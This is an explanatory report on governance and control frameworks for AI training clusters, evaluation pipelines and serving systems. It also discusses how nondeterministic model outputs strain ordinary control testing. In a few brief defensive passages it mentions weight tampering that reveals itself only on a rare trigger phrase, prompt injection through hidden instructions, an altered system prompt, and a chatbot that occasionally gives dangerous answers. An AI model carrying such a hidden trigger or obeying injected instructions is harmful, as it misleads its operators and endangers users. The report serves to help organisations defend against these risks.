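# Governance and control frameworks for AI training, serving and evaluation infrastructure

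## What is being governed, and why its results vary

Companies that develop AI models run three linked kinds of infrastructure. A training cluster consists of the accelerators, storage, networks and management machines used to train a model. Accelerators are processors built for AI arithmetic, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs). An evaluation pipeline consists of the data, software, test environments and graders used to measure the model and inform decisions about it. A serving system is the hardware and software that run the finished model to answer users' requests, which engineers call inference. The model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up, pass through all three, and anyone who holds them can run the model.

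Security managers and auditors have long governed ordinary computer systems with published lists of safeguards and tests of whether they work. AI developers can adopt much of that practice, but testing is harder because AI infrastructure often gives different results for what looks like the same input.

### One model, from training to use

In July 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued a draft map of the computing side of an AI data centre. The map, in *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), has four zones: a computing zone that both trains and runs models, a storage zone, an access zone facing the outside world, and a management zone for administration and monitoring. None is set aside for evaluation, so an organisation that starts from this map has to add the evaluation pipeline itself.

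A developer training a chat model starts with raw data from outside, which the cluster converts into tokens, the fragments of words on which the model works. The data is the first asset to protect, since it is expensive to collect and an attacker who alters it can corrupt everything the model learns from it. As training adjusts the model's weights, the cluster regularly saves checkpoints, copies of the model's state from which training can resume after a failure. At the largest sites, according to Guo and Tomlinson, hardware fails daily and sometimes hourly, so a long run needs many checkpoints. A thief who takes a late one has most of the finished model. The run's logs matter too, because without them nobody can later show which data and settings produced the weights. The decision at this stage is which checkpoint, if any, becomes a candidate for release.

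The candidate then enters the evaluation pipeline, where the assets are the test sets, the answer keys, the graders (people or programs that score the answers), and the logs of results. Test sets need to stay secret because if the questions leak into the training data, the model can score well by having already seen them. The results need protection against tampering because anyone who can alter a score can influence whether the model is released and with what safeguards. Guo and Tomlinson want a person to give final approval before a model goes into production, to prevent someone from accidentally deploying the wrong model or an unapproved one.

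Once approved, the weights go onto the serving system's machines. Requests arrive at an AI gateway, which sends each one to a server, limits how much each user can request, and may filter requests and responses. The assets now include the weights, the filters, the system prompt (standing instructions that the operator places ahead of a user's request) and the logs of requests and responses. The security team needs the logs to notice, for example, someone sending huge numbers of queries to train an imitation of the model, but the logs also contain any private information users typed. After release, the operator continues to decide whether to change the model, the software around it or the route that requests take, and after each change the old evaluation results may no longer apply.

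### The vocabulary of controls

A restaurant kitchen will do as an example for the terms that auditors use.

The kitchen has a rule that its cold store stays at or below 5 °C, and a cook reads the thermometer twice a day. That is a control: a safeguard, technical or organisational, that an organisation commits to operate and that somebody can test. NIST's *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020) has a narrower definition for security controls, which are safeguards or countermeasures protecting the confidentiality, integrity and availability of a system and its information. A restriction on who may read checkpoints is a control in both senses. (AI safety researchers also use "control" for techniques that contain a model which may be working against its operators. That is a different subject.)

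The owner's 5 °C rule came from a food-hygiene code. Such a code is a framework, meaning a published set of requirements, outcomes or controls that an organisation can adopt. Frameworks differ a good deal in how binding they are and what they govern. In *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks*, Dhiman (2026) compares a binding law, a voluntary guide and a standard against which companies can seek certification, and warns that tables matching them clause by clause tend to hide these differences.

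Now suppose the kitchen belongs to a chain. Head office decides who is responsible for the cold stores, reviews the readings every month, and pays for repairs when a store runs warm. This is a management system, meaning the policies, roles, reviews and corrections through which an organisation governs an activity. ISO/IEC 42001 covers the equivalent for AI, which ISO (2023), the international standards body, describes as a way of managing risks across an organisation "rather than looking at the details of specific AI applications". A certificate is therefore favourable evidence about the chain's management, but a customer cannot conclude from it that tonight's chicken is safe.

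A baseline is a starting selection of controls for a given level of risk. Under the code, a new branch starts with a short list of controls if it is a sandwich bar and a longer one if it cooks meat. NIST publishes three security baselines, for systems where a failure would have low, moderate or high impact, and expects organisations to tailor them. An overlay is a further published document that adapts a baseline to a special kind of system. A branch that serves raw fish, for example, can apply an overlay that adds a freezing step, tightens the temperature limit and drops the rules about deep fryers. An overlay may be stricter or less strict than the baseline, according to NIST's glossary entry *overlay*, and many systems can share one.

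When an inspector asks a kitchen for its temperature log, the log serves as evidence, meaning records that show an assessor whether a control operated as described. NIST's glossary entry *security control assessment* lists three things an assessor has to determine: whether the controls are in place correctly, operate as intended, and produce the desired outcome. A control can meet one of these criteria and fail another. If the thermometer is broken, a full log shows that the cook took readings every day, but not whether the food was cold.

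### Four reasons why results vary

An evaluator who gets two different answers from an AI model cannot conclude that something went wrong between the runs. The model may be nondeterministic, which means that the same recorded input and settings can give different results on different runs. This can happen in four separate ways, which call for different responses.

**Random sampling.** A language model does not directly produce a word. It produces a score for every token it could write next, and the serving software turns those scores into probabilities and draws one token at random. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, give the usual rule, in which token *i* has score $z_i$ and the operator chooses a temperature $T$:

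$$P(i,T)=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

If the choice is between two tokens with scores of 2 and 1, a temperature of 1 gives them probabilities of about 73% and 27%. A temperature of 0.5 changes these to about 88% and 12%. At temperature 0, the software takes the token with the higher score. This variation is deliberate, and an operator can turn it off.

**Rounding.** Computers store most of a model's numbers with a limited number of digits, so they round after each addition, and the order of the additions affects the result. For example, a computer evaluates (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ as 0 but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) as 0.1. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), by the AI company Thinking Machines, gives this example and attributes the variation in models' answers at temperature 0 mainly to server load. A busy server processes more requests together, which changes the order of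 the arithmetic for each one. The researchers sent one model the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. The answers all matched for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When the researchers used arithmetic routines whose results do not depend on load, all 1,000 answers were identical.

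Whether a rounding difference changes a model's answer depends on the model and the input. Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026), in *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, traced such errors through the layers of language models and found a stable regime, where small disturbances die out and the output stays constant, and a chaotic one, where they grow until outputs diverge. *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* (2026) reports a similar split in loops that feed a model's output back into it. In one exploratory test from that paper, on 128 addition problems, a change in how the hardware grouped the requests altered 47% of a small model's answers. When the researchers reset the model's internal state to match a reference run before every step, so that differences could not accumulate, the share fell to 0.8%. In another setting, where two models got 90 and 96 of 96 problems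 right, the grouping changed no answers. A developer therefore probably has to measure the effect of rounding on the task in hand.

**Hardware faults.** Some chips return a wrong result without raising any error, which engineers call silent data corruption. Guo and Tomlinson report that many defective chips pass manufacturers' tests. Rounding can also make two outputs disagree, but it does so on hardware that is working as designed. An evaluator who sees only the two outputs can't tell whether rounding or a faulty chip caused the difference.

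**Unrecorded changes.** The evaluator may also be testing a different system without knowing it. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) lists the parts that a provider can change after release without changing the model's public name: the weights, the system prompt, the safety filters, the documents the system can search, the routing of requests and the tokenizer that cuts text into tokens. The Chinese developer DeepSeek has offered several successive versions of a model under the name deepseek-chat since May 2024. Its changelog records the move to version 2.5, but a test report that gave only the name would not show which version the tester had used.

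Such changes are not rare. Chauvin and colleagues queried 189 model endpoints (the addresses to which customers' software sends requests) every hour for more than four months, looking for lasting shifts in token probabilities. They detected likely changes at a rate of 2.2 per endpoint per year at the hosting company Fireworks and 0.8 at Chutes. Their method does not distinguish a new model from a new set of GPUs, so some of these shifts may be harmless. Other changes are clearly not harmless. In 2025, users of X encountered three modified system prompts in the chatbot Grok. Its developer, xAI, blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update. *API-TAIL* (2026) points out that legitimate providers also differ in how they serve the same model, which adds to the confusion.

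Abraham and Bucknall examined only the public information from nine developers and found that none of it let an outsider confirm that the model being served was the one described in its safety documents. A developer might keep perfect internal records and still do badly on this measure, but its own staff could explain the change.

### What a fixed seed removes

People who want repeatable results often begin by fixing the random seed. A computer generates "random" numbers with a formula that starts from the seed, so the same seed always gives the same sequence. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) explains that in inference, the seed determines which token the software draws from the model's probabilities. Training also has random steps, such as shuffling the data, with their own seeds to record.

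A fixed seed removes the variation due to random sampling, but not the variation due to rounding, faulty chips or unrecorded changes. Rounding can even change which token a given seed selects. Suppose the likelier of the two tokens above is chosen whenever the random number is below 0.7311, and the seed produces 0.7310. If rounding on another run lowers the threshold to 0.7309, the same random number selects the other token, and everything the model writes afterwards may change too. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) cites research against the common belief that temperature 0, fixed seeds and handling one request at a time together guarantee consistent outputs. According to *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), OpenAI warns its customers that identical requests may give slightly different outputs over time, and offers a "fingerprint" of the system alongside the seed to help them track changes.

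Whether a result counts as nondeterministic depends on what was recorded. Thinking Machines points out that a server can be entirely deterministic, given every request it is handling at that moment, and still look random to each user, who cannot see the other requests. Variation from sampling or a changed system prompt can likewise be explained once someone records the seed or the prompt version. Some of the apparent randomness in AI systems is therefore due to incomplete records. That is encouraging for anyone designing controls, though recording everything costs money and some gaps, such as silent chip failures, are hard to close at any price.

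### Repeatable does not mean predictable

A system is nondeterministic if repeating an input can produce a different result. It is unpredictable if nobody can tell from its results so far how it will respond to a new input. The two are easily confused, and the literature does not always separate them. Islam and colleagues, for example, use "unpredictability" for the effects of rounding.

A model can have either property without the other. A perfectly repeatable model could refuse a dangerous request every time, but comply every time when the user adds a comma. Testers would have to vary the input to discover this, because rerunning the original request on a fully repeatable system adds no information about the model's behaviour after the first run. The Feynman experiment shows the reverse case. The wording varied from run to run, but both versions were true at the point where the answers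 first split (Queens is part of New York City), and someone who had seen a few hundred answers could have forecast the proportions quite well.

Making a model repeatable makes its tests easier to check and its faults easier to trace, but it does not make the model safer.

This is a problem for the controls. NIST's glossary entry *Test* describes a test as exercising something under specified conditions "to compare actual with expected behavior". That comparison is simple when there is one expected behaviour. The kitchen's rule allows some variation because it sets a limit of 5 °C, so 3.8 °C today and 4.2 °C tomorrow both pass. Nobody has yet written down such a limit for many controls over AI infrastructure, and a result that differs from yesterday's might come from a random draw, a busy server, a bad chip or a model that somebody swapped overnight. How must a control change when its test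 can give a different result tomorrow?

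## Choosing the frameworks

Most controls come from published frameworks. Dozens of these exist and they overlap, but two frameworks on the same subject often serve different purposes. For example, an organisation might have a rule that only six named engineers may read checkpoints. NIST's catalogue SP 800-53 contains the general form of that rule. ISO/IEC 27001 requires managers to assign responsibility for it and review how it is working. In a SOC 2 report, an accountant tells customers whether the rule operated over a set period, such as January to June. The law may add its own duty, as in California, where the largest developers must publish how they protect unreleased weights. A team should choose a framework by what it needs the framework to do, because looking for the "best" one will probably lead to the wrong choice.

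### Is anyone managing the risk?

ISO/IEC 27001 governs how an organisation manages information security. The organisation chooses a scope, assesses the risks within it, selects controls, audits itself and corrects what it finds. The 2022 edition lists 93 controls in an annex, and the organisation must state which it applies and why it omits the rest. Outside bodies certify the result. The scope is the first thing to check on a certificate, because a company can certify its head office and customer portal while leaving out the training cluster. Each organisation also decides how much risk to accept, so two certified companies may protect their model weights very differently. The standard doesn't specifically address training data quality or model behaviour.

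ISO/IEC 42001 applies the same method to AI. Dhiman counts 38 controls under nine objectives in its main annex. The standard also requires a risk assessment, and an impact assessment for systems that could seriously affect people or society. A certificate typically lasts three years, with a surveillance audit each year. The two ISO standards share a structure, so a company can run both with one set of reviews and internal audits. ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't explain how to build a cluster. It also doesn't define unacceptable risk, which Dhiman notes has to come from context, a contract or the law.

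ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, recommends ISO/IEC 42001 as preparation for the EU's AI Act but warns that the standard "will never be your legal shield". That seems right, because the Act regulates particular systems and models, and a well-run company can still put an unlawful one on the market.

ISACA also publishes COBIT, a framework for governing all of an organisation's IT. The 2019 edition has 40 objectives and separates the board's job (setting direction and checking on it) from the managers' job of carrying it out. ITIL is a guide to running IT services day to day, and its fourth edition describes 34 practices, including handling incidents, changes and releases. Only individuals can be certified in COBIT and ITIL, so a company that wants a certificate for its service management has to use ISO/IEC 20000-1.

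Neither COBIT nor ITIL offers much guidance on model weights or evaluation, but ITIL's practice for approving and recording changes is useful for a serving system, where somebody may alter a prompt or a filter every week. A company that already uses COBIT or ITIL should apply the same procedures to its AI infrastructure, while one that uses neither can adopt ITIL's change practice and probably skip the rest.

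### What results should the controls achieve?

The NIST Cybersecurity Framework 2.0 (2024) lists desirable outcomes under six functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. One outcome, for instance, is that the organisation manages the identities and credentials of its users and machines. Each organisation decides how to achieve these outcomes. The framework is voluntary, and NIST does not certify organisations against it. It works better than a catalogue of a thousand controls for explaining to a board where the company is weak, and security chiefs often use it for that purpose.

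NIST is adapting this framework to AI. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) sets priorities for each outcome in three areas: securing the components of AI systems, using AI for cyber defence, and resisting attacks that use AI. The first area is the relevant one for training, serving and evaluation infrastructure. The profile is a preliminary draft, and NIST planned to follow it with a fuller public draft in 2026. NIST held working sessions in April and May, but its project page, *Cyber SI Profile*, still lists the status as "Reviewing Comments" and offers only the December 2025 text. *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026) lists the profile's stability over time as one theme of the January 2026 workshop. A company can use the draft for ideas, but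 it would be unwise to write its numbering into contracts.

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) goes beyond security to cover other harm to people, organisations and society, including unfairness and loss of privacy. It has four functions: "govern" (setting policies and responsibilities), "map" (establishing what a system is for and whom it could affect), "measure" (testing the system) and "manage" (deciding what to do about the results). In 2024 NIST added a profile for generative AI. By Dhiman's count, it has twelve risk areas and more than 200 suggested actions.

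For an evaluation pipeline, the AI RMF's "measure" function is probably the most useful part of any general framework. Security frameworks can keep a test set secret, but they offer little guidance on whether the test measures the right thing. The AI RMF leaves infrastructure protection to other documents, and Megas and colleagues note that it refers readers to the Cybersecurity Framework. The AI RMF is also voluntary and offers no certification. NIST is now revising it, partly because the White House instructed the agency in a July 2025 plan to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change. Those removals should have little effect on a company's infrastructure controls.

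### Which safeguards, exactly?

NIST SP 800-53 is a catalogue of more than a thousand security and privacy controls and enhancements, grouped into 20 families, from access control to supply chains. Many have blanks for the organisation to fill in, such as how often to review a list of accounts. US federal agencies must use the catalogue. According to Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security*, contractors must also follow it under federal procurement rules and FedRAMP, the government's authorisation programme for cloud services. There is no general certificate for SP 800-53, but a FedRAMP authorisation serves a similar purpose for cloud services sold to government.

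The catalogue is strong on what ISO/IEC 42001 leaves open, such as who can log in, what the machines record and how data can leave the network. But it treats model weights like any other valuable file, and applying all its controls would not show an organisation whether its model helps people make weapons.

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, publishes a catalogue of controls made for AI, called the AI Controls Matrix. Version 1.1, released in June 2026, has 247 control objectives in 18 domains (Bregkou, 2026, *AI Controls Matrix v1.1*). It extends the alliance's older matrix for cloud services and adds a domain of 13 controls on model security, covering threats such as poisoned models and stolen weights. The controls are short. One in the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) requires independent audits "at least annually",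 and the guidance beneath it explains how to choose the assessors and what to record. The alliance has separate guidance for companies that build models, build applications, orchestrate services, supply cloud computing or simply use AI. A company can publish a self-assessment in the alliance's STAR registry (level 1) or have an outside auditor certify it (level 2).

Bregkou also compared the matrix with other frameworks, control by control. Of the 247 controls, 110 had no counterpart in the AI RMF and its generative AI profile, and 85 had none in the EU AI Act. The missing controls included those for data-centre security and business continuity. Only 5 controls had no counterpart in ISO/IEC 42001.

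These figures suggest that neither the AI RMF nor the AI Act will secure a data centre. However, the Cloud Security Alliance was scoring its own matrix, and the comparison only checks how well other frameworks cover the matrix's controls, so it does not count the legal duties that the matrix omits. The ISO figure also looks generous. Bregkou rates 145 of the matrix's controls as fully covered by a standard with only 38 controls, which suggests that broad ISO wording was enough for a full rating. The matrix also has gaps, and the alliance is adding an annex on catastrophic risks, including the loss of human oversight, in four phases that run until December 2027.

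### NIST's unfinished overlays for AI

The obvious remedy for the catalogue's silence on AI is an overlay, and NIST has been working on a set since 2025. It plans to cover five use cases:

- adapting and using generative AI
- using and fine-tuning predictive AI, which forecasts or classifies
- using a single AI agent
- using several agents together
- security controls for AI developers

A company with its own training cluster needs the last overlay, which NIST has not yet published. When NIST updated the project page for *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* on 20 October 2026, the only overlay text available was an annotated outline from January for predictive AI. NIST originally aimed to publish a first public draft in early fiscal 2026, which means late 2025. The January outline moved that target to the quarter ending in June 2026, and NIST seems to have missed that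 too. It hopes to finish the series in 2027, "pending available resources".

NIST's outline (2026) gives some idea of what a developer will eventually get. It works through two examples, a system that predicts when machinery will fail and one that screens job applicants. For each control, the overlay will name the stages of a model's life where the control applies and adapt its text to AI. The outline's table adds explanatory discussion to all eleven sample controls and a recommended setting to one, but it adds no new requirements. For the control on least privilege, which limits everyone to the access they need, the discussion extends the rule from users to "services, models, and pipelines". This extension is sensible, but an experienced security engineer would probably have made it anyway.

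A bigger problem for frontier developers is that the outline assumes the organisation has already put NIST's moderate-impact baseline in place. NIST defines "moderate" as meaning that a failure could do serious harm, and "high" as meaning severe or catastrophic harm. The moderate baseline looks too low for the weights of a leading model, which a foreign intelligence service might try to steal, though it may be right for a tool that predicts when a pump will break. NIST has asked for comments on the assumption and intends to revisit it.

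NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* describes the planned developer overlay as a mapping from the SP 800-53 controls to two existing documents, SP 800-218A on secure development of generative models and the draft AI 800-1 on the misuse of powerful models. Until NIST releases the overlay, developers can read both documents and do the mapping themselves.

Readers may also have trouble finding the project because NIST renamed it in October 2026, from "Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems" to "Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems". The new name came after an executive order of 29 September required federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Only the terminology changed; the five use cases are the same, and NIST has not altered its earlier documents.

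### What can a customer check?

Before sending data to an AI company, businesses in the United States often ask for a SOC 2 report so that they don't have to inspect the company's security themselves. In the report, an independent accountant gives an opinion on the company's controls. The American Institute of CPAs sets the criteria in five categories: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Only security is compulsory. The company writes its own controls to meet the criteria. A type 1 report assesses the design of those controls on a single date, while a type 2 report also assesses whether they worked over a period, commonly six or twelve months.

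A SOC 2 examination produces a report, though people often call it a "certification". The report contains a description of the system, the accountant's tests and any failures. It is worth reading because accountants may have examined quite different things at two companies with clean opinions. The criteria don't specifically cover dangerous capabilities or the quality of evaluations. A company that sells access to a model will naturally include its serving system first, and may leave out the cluster where it is training its next model.

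### Duties that are not optional

The EU's AI Act binds companies that put AI systems or models on the European market, wherever they are based. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026, days before a large part of the Act was due to apply. The current dates below come from the European Parliament research service's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) and National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

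| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Most bans on particular uses, and a duty to support staff's AI literacy |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of companies that provide general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Enforcement of those duties, and transparency duties for chatbots and generated content |
| 2 December 2026 | New bans on systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child abuse material, and the end of a grace period for marking generated content |
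| 2 December 2027 | Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices |

The Omnibus delayed the high-risk rules partly because the technical standards were late. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and the first standard, on quality management for AI providers, came out only in October 2026. The rules for general-purpose models were not delayed, so headlines about a delay could mislead a model developer.

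Those rules have two levels. Every provider of a general-purpose model must adopt a copyright policy, publish a summary of the training content and, unless an exemption for open models applies, document the model. Providers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, must also evaluate the model, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents, and secure both the model and its physical infrastructure. These duties apply directly to all three kinds of infrastructure. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* lists the risks, including loss of control, cyber offence, and chemical and biological incidents.

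A voluntary code of practice fills in the details. Its *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) applies only to providers of models with systemic risk, and covers their models but not the products built on them. Commitment 6 requires signatories to protect models and their physical infrastructure against theft and unauthorised release throughout the model's life. The Future of Life Institute (2025) compares this commitment with several companies' own policies. Signatories must first define which attackers they intend to withstand (Measure 6.1), then adopt safeguards strong enough to do so (Measure 6.2). An appendix lists safeguards to consider. The requirements also cover insider risks, which a company focused on foreign hackers might neglect.

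The European Commission accepts the code as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance, and promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty. But according to the European Parliament's briefing, only a harmonised standard creates a legal presumption of compliance, and by October 2026 the Commission had not even requested one for general-purpose models. A signatory therefore has a good but not conclusive argument that it complies.

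Two American states have laws for the same group of developers. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026 to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties and must publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must explain how the company assesses catastrophic risks, uses national and international standards, and secures unreleased weights. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. Penalties reach $1 million per violation.

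New York's RAISE Act, which the state amended to follow California's law closely, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It shortens the usual deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours, and penalties for repeat violations reach $3 million. President Trump ordered federal agencies in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws, so developers' lawyers should keep checking that both laws remain valid.

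Neither state tells developers which controls to run. A company could comply with California's law by publishing a weak security plan and following it, although customers, journalists and the state's attorney general would be able to see the plan. The EU's duty to provide adequate security is tougher on paper, but how much tougher it is in practice will depend on how the Commission uses enforcement powers it has had only since August.

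### Promises that developers write for themselves

Leading laboratories were publishing safety frameworks, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, before any law required them. These documents typically describe dangerous capabilities, such as giving substantial help with building a biological weapon, and the safeguards the company will have in place if its model reaches them. They are the only frameworks here that tie security to evaluation results, so a company may have to protect its cluster better if an evaluation shows that its model has reached one of these capabilities.

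The weakness is that the company writes the thresholds, judges whether it has reached them and can change the text. There is no certificate. California's law limits this discretion a little by making it illegal for a large developer to depart from its published framework. The developer can still rewrite the framework if it publishes the new version, with its reasons, within 30 days of a material change.

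Companies can start from a free template by METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR drew it mainly from the EU code but does not promise that a company using it will fully comply. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares a late draft of the code with what companies were already doing, which can help a newcomer find precedents.

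### A procedure for choosing

A company can choose frameworks in four steps. First, it lists its legal duties, which are not negotiable. Second, it finds out what proof its customers demand, which determines which audits are worth paying for. Third, it decides which attackers it must withstand, which determines how strong its controls need to be. Fourth, it identifies any infrastructure still uncovered and adds individual controls there instead of adopting another framework. Companies often start with customer demands because a sale depends on a SOC 2 report. They can then spend a year documenting the serving system while the model weights remain on a poorly secured cluster.

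Suppose a frontier developer has its own cluster, has trained a chat model with more than 10²⁶ operations, earns $3 billion a year, and sells to European businesses and US federal agencies.

Nearly every law above applies to the company. It must meet the EU's duties for models with systemic risk, as well as California's and, from January, New York's duties for large developers. Its chatbot also falls under the EU's transparency rules. Signing the EU code's security chapter is probably the easiest way to organise these duties, because the code, like California's law, requires a written safety framework, and the company can draft one document that satisfies both.

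The company's business customers will most likely want both a SOC 2 Type 2 report, which American buyers tend to ask for, and an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate, which European buyers tend to ask for. ISO/IEC 42001 costs less to add once ISO/IEC 27001 is in place. Federal agencies require SP 800-53 controls through FedRAMP. All these customers care mainly about the serving system, so the company itself has to take the initiative to include the training cluster and the evaluation pipeline in the scope.

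The third step affects the choice of frameworks most. Measure 6.1 requires the company to name its potential attackers, and for weights this valuable the list should include hostile states and its own staff. That points to NIST's high-impact baseline. The baseline was designed for government systems in general, so the company will also need more specialised material for the cluster, such as the SL5 standard and NIST's draft SP 800-239.

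The largest remaining gap is in evaluation. The controls in SP 800-53 can protect the answer keys and the logs, but the company needs the AI RMF's "measure" function to judge the tests themselves. It can use the AI Controls Matrix as a checklist for other gaps, especially in the model security domain, without seeking a STAR certificate. The company has little reason to introduce COBIT unless the board already uses it.

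**A small company serving an open-weight model on rented hardware.** A fifteen-person company in Dublin downloads a model whose developer has published the weights, runs it on GPUs rented from a hosting company, and sells it to shops as a customer-service chatbot under its own brand.

The company is not a frontier developer, and the two state laws do not apply to it. Light fine-tuning does not make it the provider of a general-purpose model either, because the European Commission's guidelines set the usual threshold at a third of the computing used to train the original. But it does provide an AI system, and Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains that the transparency duties cover any organisation that puts its own brand on a chatbot. The company must make clear to shoppers that they are talking to a machine, and mark generated content so that software can detect it. The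 same article advises most organisations to ask their model supplier for help with the marking, but a company that runs downloaded weights may have no supplier to ask and may have to build the marking itself. Mondaq's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, though the Act applies the lower figure to small companies. If a shop wants to use the chatbot to screen job applicants, the high-risk rules will apply from December 2027, and the company may prefer to forbid that use in its contracts.

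The first customers will probably send security questionnaires. The AI Controls Matrix includes a questionnaire with 320 questions. That is a lot for fifteen people, but the company can answer them once, publish the result as a level 1 self-assessment and send every customer the link. If a large retailer insists on an outside audit, the company should pay for either SOC 2 or ISO/IEC 27001, depending on which the retailer accepts. It can rely largely on the hosting company's reports for the locks, guards and power supply, after checking that the reports cover the building it uses.

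Anyone can download the model weights this company uses, so a thief gains nothing by stealing them. The likely attackers are ordinary criminals who want to steal shoppers' conversations or use the company's passwords to run their own jobs on its GPUs. NIST's moderate baseline has nearly 300 controls and enhancements, which is too many for a company this size unless a customer requires the baseline. The company can use the Cybersecurity Framework's outcomes as its plan and add a few dozen controls from SP 800-53 where the staff need precise wording.

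Model files in some formats can run hidden code when a server loads them, and an altered copy of a popular model can look just like the original. The AI Controls Matrix has a control for storing models in safe formats and another against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in the text that a model reads. The company should adopt both and follow ITIL's practice of recording every change with the name of the person who approved it. It can postpone ISO/IEC 42001 until a customer asks for it.

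## Where the frameworks assume a deterministic system

Critics often complain that the older frameworks assume a deterministic system. Dhiman similarly argues that AI governance, unlike traditional IT governance, must account for non-deterministic behaviour.

The wording of the controls only partly supports the complaint. FedRAMP's *System and Information Integrity (SI)* and *Assessment, Authorization, and Monitoring (CA)* reproduce the current text of two families in NIST's SP 800-53 catalogue, which together contain 127 controls and enhancements (an enhancement is an addition to a control, numbered in brackets). The word "deterministic" occurs in only one of them, SI-19(6), which requires organisations to protect privacy by adding "non-deterministic noise" to the results they report. Even so, engineers and auditors who apply the catalogue tend to rely on six assumptions that can fail for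 a model.

### An approved configuration fixes the behaviour

CM-2 requires an organisation to maintain "a current baseline configuration of the system", where "baseline" means the approved components and settings, not a starting selection of controls. CM-3 requires someone to approve each change, and an enhancement requires staff to test changes before finalising them. FedRAMP's *Configuration Management (CM)* has the full text. Readers may naturally infer that a system whose configuration nobody has changed still behaves as it did on the day of the test.

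The assumption that a system's behavior changes only when someone changes its settings is close enough to true for a payroll server, but not for a model server. A model server's answers depend partly on its load, as Thinking Machines found, so they can change without anyone touching a setting or approving a change. NIST's outline for predictive AI also warns that "minor configuration changes could significantly alter model behavior". For example, an engineer might let a server handle more requests together, expecting only to save money, and alter a good share of the answers.

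Most of the control is still useful. A company that doesn't know which weights, system prompt, filters and numerical settings were running at noon is unlikely to be able to explain a strange answer from noon. NIST's outline helps by including models and data pipelines in the baseline configuration. Under CM-4(2), staff must also verify after a change that the affected controls are still "producing the desired outcome", so they have to check behaviour as well as settings. But the company can no longer use a clean change log as evidence that the model behaves as it did last month.

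### One passed test settles the matter

CA-2 requires an organisation to assess "the extent to which" its controls work, which allows an answer such as "97% of the time". When NIST released its draft guide for assessors, *Assessing Security and Privacy Controls in Information Systems and Organizations* (2021), it said that assessments are not about "checklists, simple pass/fail results" or paperwork. But in the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Assessing security requirements for specified information (ITSP.10.171-01)* (2026), which adapts another NIST guide, every finding is either "satisfied" or "other than satisfied".

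An assessor who sees a firewall block a forbidden connection can fairly record "satisfied" after one attempt, because the firewall will apply the same rule to the next one. But if a chatbot gives a dangerous answer to a particular request 2% of the time, an assessor who tries the request once has a 98% chance of seeing a refusal. If the runs are independent, an assessor who tries it ten times still has an 82% chance of seeing only refusals, while a user who sends it 100 times has an 87% chance of getting the dangerous answer at least once.

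Assessors can keep the two-way verdict if the statement they test contains a rate. "The model refuses this request" is only partly true of this chatbot, but with enough runs an assessor can find that "The model complies less than 1% of the time" is false. The Canadian guide also allows "other than satisfied" when the assessor could not obtain enough information, which seems the right verdict on a test with too few runs.

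### An unchanged file means an unchanged function

SI-7 requires "integrity verification tools to detect unauthorized changes" to software, firmware and information. The usual tool is a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from a file. Changing even one number in a model's weights changes the hash. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* mentions developer-supplied hashes as a way to verify software under a related control, SA-10(1).

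SI-7 only covers changes to files. People infer that an unchanged file will function the same way, and for ordinary programs they are usually right.

An AI system's behavior often changes while the hash of its model weights stays the same. Somebody may edit the system prompt, as happened with Grok in 2025, or a faulty chip may produce wrong answers from intact weights. A chatbot that searches the web can behave differently because a web page has changed, and operators can't hash the whole web. A different hash doesn't always mean different behavior either, since saving the same weights in another file format changes the hash but not the model's function.

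SI-7 still works without changes. Behavioural tests are bad at catching a tampered model because an attacker can make the tampering show only when a user types a rare phrase. If someone tampered with the weights after the company approved them, comparing their hash with the approved version's reveals the change immediately. The operator should also hash the prompts, filters and serving software. A match proves only that nobody has altered the files.

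### Valid inputs can be specified

SI-10 is one line, "Check the validity of the following information inputs", with a blank where the organisation lists the inputs. STIGViewer's *Information Input Validation* reproduces NIST's example of a field that accepts only numbers from 1 to 100, so "387" and "abc" are invalid. The control works because someone can write down which values the field accepts.

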